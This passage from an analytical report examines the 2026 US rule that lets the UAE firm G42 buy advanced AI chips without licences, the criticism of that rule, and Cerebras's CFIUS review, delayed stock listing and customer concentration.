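G42's removal of Huawei equipment is good evidence that this kind of bargaining can work. But G42 made that concession while Washington was still withholding the chips. Now that Washington has allowed G42 unlimited purchases, it has less to bargain with, and most of its remaining leverage is the April 2027 deadline.

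The Trump administration also presented the July rule as a reward for military cooperation. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, its role in Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran) and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Military help is a reason to favour the UAE, but it does not show who will use G42's computers. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, welcomed the decision, as did Andrew Feldman of Cerebras, which had a commercial interest in it.

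### The case against

Some critics doubt that the United States got much in return. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. However, BIS said the UAE would match its purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post. Chris McGuire, a former Biden and Trump administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that sales to the UAE would worsen a chip shortage in the United States and called the country a potential "backdoor for China". The war has added a physical risk, because Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

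The objection about verification is more serious. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 5 August 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the UAE, unlike every other country in A:5, belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls, and that smugglers have long moved controlled goods through it to China and the Middle East. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cites five people as saying that career staff at Commerce had warned against granting the access.

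BIS responded to this kind of worry in the rule itself, calling the UAE a regional leader in trade controls and noting that the bureau keeps an export control officer there. But four days after the rule took effect, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing that his enforcement unit was overburdened, Legis1 reported. Licences had let the government ask questions before each shipment. Without them, it depends more on inspections afterwards and on what G42 chooses to disclose.

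Critics also see a conflict of interest. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, and the family reportedly received about $187 million from the deal, according to a letter to Commerce from the office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat. The purchase became public only a year later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed the response that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest". Helberg denied that the investment had secured the chips, saying the administration wants to export them anyway.

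No investigation has found that the payment influenced a decision. Commerce took another ten months to license any chips for G42 and then approved far fewer than the company wanted, which does not look like a simple purchase of access. The July rule is harder to defend this way because it gave the sheikh's company unlimited access over the reported objections of Commerce staff. Warren asked Lutnick for any risk analysis the department had done before it changed the UAE's status.

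## How did the scrutiny affect Cerebras?

Cerebras ran into trouble over a sale of its own stock, though most of the argument over G42 concerned what G42 might do with American hardware. In May 2024, Cerebras agreed to sell G42 about 22.9 million new shares for $335 million, which gave CFIUS a reason to examine the company just as it was preparing to go public.

### The foreign investment review

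Cerebras and G42 sent CFIUS a joint voluntary notice of the purchase. Companies file these notices because CFIUS rarely reopens a deal it has cleared, but it can review an unreported deal even after closing, and the president can then order the buyer to sell. The law allows 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation.

The two companies then changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and in September 2024 they asked CFIUS for permission to withdraw the notice. CFIUS usually grants such requests but does not have to. Cerebras published its prospectus on 30 September while the matter was still open, and in October it postponed the listing.

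CFIUS does not approve stock market listings, so Cerebras could legally have gone public without waiting for the review to end. But investors buying the new shares would not have known whether the $335 million was coming, who would own about a sixth of the company, or whether the government was about to impose conditions on an investor that was also the customer behind 87% of Cerebras's revenue.

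The case continued into 2025, partly because the new Trump administration had not yet filled senior posts involved in CFIUS decisions. On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved all open issues with the committee. EnterpriseAM described the outcome as clearance for G42 to buy non-voting shares. CFIUS must keep its cases confidential and published no decision, so outsiders do not know whether it approved the purchase, accepted that it had no authority over it, or obtained promises in return.

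### Why the votes mattered

CFIUS's regulations define control as the power to decide important company matters, whether or not the investor uses it, and set no minimum stake. Control usually comes from votes, but board seats, special shares and contracts can also provide it. The regulations exempt a stake with 10% or less of the votes if the investor is purely passive. A one-sixth stake in Cerebras with ordinary voting rights would have exceeded that limit, but non-voting shares do not count towards it.

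A 2018 law lets CFIUS review smaller stakes in sensitive technology companies, again with no minimum size. Even a 1% stake can fall under review, but only if it gives the investor a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say over the technology other than by voting shares. A non-voting stake with none of these rights generally falls outside both tests.

CFIUS still had a plausible argument for keeping the case, which was that G42 might have enough leverage as a customer to influence important decisions without any votes. G42 supplied most of Cerebras's revenue, had paid for equipment in advance and held an option on discounted stock. But this leverage came mainly from purchase contracts, which CFIUS does not review on their own, and G42 would have had it without buying more shares.

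The change to non-voting shares addressed only one of the dangers that officials saw in G42, influence through ownership. It reduced that influence only partly, because G42 would still have held a large financial interest. It had no effect on the risks of diversion, remote access or the transfer of know-how, since G42's rights over the machines did not depend on its shares.

### The second attempt and the missing $335 million

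Cerebras could have revived the listing in the spring of 2025, once the review was over, but it withdrew its application in October. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* links the withdrawal to regulatory scrutiny and to concern about the company's reliance on G42. The dates fit the second reason better, as Cerebras had settled the CFIUS case six months earlier. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, said the prospectus was out of date. Cerebras had also just raised $1.1 billion from private investors, so it could afford to wait until it had newer accounts that showed a different customer list.

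Cerebras filed again to go public in April 2026. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 11 May, the company expected to sell 30 million shares at $150 to $160 each. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, it completed the offering on 15 May, selling 34.5 million shares at $185 each and receiving about $6.2 billion after costs.

G42 almost certainly never completed its own purchase on the 2024 terms, because the share counts in Cerebras's accounts leave no room for it:

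- At the end of 2025 Cerebras had no non-voting common shares outstanding.
- During 2025 it issued about 30.4 million preferred shares for $1.08 billion, which matches the private funding round.
- In the first quarter of 2026 it issued 11.4 million more preferred shares for about $1 billion, and 2 million non-voting common shares for $15 million.

None of these appears to match a sale of 22.9 million shares for $335 million. The 2025 results also include a large gain from the end of a "forward contract", very probably the G42 agreement. A promise to sell stock at a fixed $14.66 becomes a larger liability as the stock rises in value, and cancelling it removes the liability. The *Risk Factors* chapter of the 2026 prospectus reports a 2025 profit of $237.8 million, or a loss of $75.7 million excluding this gain and the cost of paying staff in stock. The gain must therefore have been more than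 $313 million.

The accounts do not make clear who ended the agreement or why. Cerebras's other shareholders benefited when it ended, since G42's 22.9 million shares would have been worth about $4.2 billion at the listing price.

G42's stake at the time of the listing was probably small. If it kept the shares it bought in 2021 and acquired no others, it owned less than 1%, because Cerebras had issued so much new stock since. Even if G42 also owned every non-voting share outstanding in June 2026, those shares would have added only 1.6%.

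### Who pays Cerebras now

G42 accounted for 85% of Cerebras's $290.3 million revenue in 2024, or about $247 million. In 2025, G42's share fell to 24% of $510.0 million, or about $122 million, roughly half the previous year's amount. But MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, accounted for another 62%, or about $316 million, so the two Emirati customers together provided 86% of Cerebras's revenue, roughly $439 million.

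Cerebras classes G42 and MBZUAI as related parties, which in accounting usually means that one can significantly influence the other or that a third party can significantly influence both. Investors had as much reason at the end of 2025 as in 2024 to worry that decisions in Abu Dhabi could cause the company to fail.

| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | All other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
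| 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | Not listed separately | 15%, including any sales to MBZUAI |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% | 62% | 14% |
| First quarter of 2025 | $99.5 million | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4 million | 11% | 63% | 26% |

In its quarterly figures, Cerebras called its two largest customers A and B and said they were related. Customer A owed 78% of the company's unpaid bills at the end of 2025, the same share the prospectus gives for MBZUAI, so customer A is evidently the university and customer B is G42.

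Quarterly revenue from other customers did rise, from about $12 million to $50 million in a year, and $16.9 million of that came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In December 2025, OpenAI committed to buying 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras over several years, in a deal worth more than $20 billion, with an option on another 1,250 megawatts.

Mainly because of this contract, Cerebras had $25 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of March 2026, about 49 times its 2025 revenue. It expected to record 16% of that, or $4 billion, by March 2028. That averages $500 million a quarter, more than two and a half times its total revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Emirati customers' share of revenue will shrink considerably unless their orders grow just as fast.

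Later results are consistent with this. With its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) forecast 2026 core revenue, which excludes certain accounting items, of $880 million to $890 million. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), the company raised that forecast to between $940 million and $960 million in November, when it reported third-quarter revenue of $210.8 million, up 55% from a year earlier. Cloud and other services made up $141.9 million of that revenue, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million over the same period. OpenAI buys capacity as a service, so its growing use of Cerebras machines would produce this shift. But the split is only indirect evidence about the Emirati share, because G42 and MBZUAI can also buy services.

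Amazon's cloud division, AWS, signed a term sheet with Cerebras in March 2026 that included a binding multi-year lease, but the companies still had to negotiate the full contract. Deals with Oracle and Microsoft followed. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, noted that Cerebras's backlog had grown only from $25 billion to $26 billion between August and the end of the third quarter, which did little to ease concerns that the newer deals were small. Feldman expected revenue from Microsoft to begin in early 2027.

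Cerebras has reduced its dependence on Abu Dhabi largely by coming to depend on OpenAI. OpenAI can end part or all of its contract if Cerebras misses delivery dates. It has also lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras might have to repay immediately if the contract ended. The contract restricts sales to certain OpenAI competitors, which makes it harder for Cerebras to find other large customers. OpenAI also holds warrants (rights to buy stock at a set price) for non-voting Cerebras shares. In 2024, G42 was likewise a dominant customer that provided money early and had rights to buy stock. CFIUS has no comparable role with OpenAI because OpenAI is American.

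### What the July 2026 rule does for Cerebras

The rule BIS issued in July 2026 lets approved entities in the UAE receive advanced AI hardware without a licence. It applies to Cerebras's systems because the export categories depend on performance. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and a score of 4,800 is enough for the strictest category. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second for the CS-3, which gives a score of 2 million at 16 bits. The official method may count fewer operations, but the advertised speed would have to be more than 400 times too high for the CS-3 to score below 4,800.

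The exemption in the BIS rule depends on who finally receives the hardware and who uses it, whichever company makes it, according to the text in the Federal Register. Cerebras can therefore ship to G42 and Core42 without a licence, though the rule does not name it, at least until their approval lapses in April 2027. Cerebras already held licences for G42, but it no longer needs individual permission, so BIS can no longer attach security conditions to each new licence.

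The omission matters more if Cerebras wants to run its own data centre in the Emirates, because it would then be the recipient of the machines and it is not on the list. American companies can apply for approval, but Cerebras, unlike Microsoft or Google, would need a licence until BIS approves it.

It is unclear whether MBZUAI counts as approved. BIS did not list the university by name. Emirati government agencies are exempt, and Abu Dhabi's government founded MBZUAI, but BIS excluded state-owned corporations and bodies that merely receive government grants from the exemption. A public university might or might not qualify, because the rule does not define "government agency". It is also unclear whether MBZUAI can rely on its connection with G42. BIS extended approval to all subsidiaries of the eight American companies, but did not generally extend it to G42's affiliates. Cerebras's accounts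 treat the university as a related party, but that does not make it part of G42. A machine sent to G42 would still need a licence if MBZUAI were one of its end users and had no approval of its own.

Only BIS can settle this, by answering a request from MBZUAI or by amending the list. Meanwhile, Cerebras can keep selling to the university under its licences, which carry security conditions. The rule's immediate benefit is modest because G42 supplied only 11% of Cerebras's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, while MBZUAI supplied 63%.

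The rule may help Cerebras more through its new American customers. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are on the approved list, and any of them could install Cerebras systems in the UAE without a licence if all the end users were also approved. None appears to have announced plans to do so.

### How much of the delay came from China?

Cerebras completed its listing nineteen and a half months after publishing its first prospectus. The CFIUS case was open for the first six months, the part of the wait that G42's Chinese ties could most directly explain. A 2022 executive order directed CFIUS to consider an investor's links to other countries, and American officials had been pressing G42 about China since 2023, so the subject probably came up during the review.

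CFIUS would probably have reviewed the purchase even if G42 had never dealt with Huawei, because G42's chairman was a foreign government's national security adviser and the company wanted to buy about a sixth of an American maker of advanced AI chips. G42's Chinese ties may have made the review longer and harder to close. The vacant posts in Washington also prolonged it, but CFIUS publishes nothing about its cases, so outsiders can't tell how much of the six months was due to each cause.

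The remaining thirteen months of the delay had more to do with business. New tariffs unsettled stock markets in April 2025, days after the review ended, and several other companies postponed their listings. Cerebras then raised money privately and let its prospectus go out of date. Investors' unease about G42 may have contributed, but a single customer supplying 85% of revenue would have worried them whatever its nationality. G42's Chinese ties added the possibility that the US government would cut that customer off.
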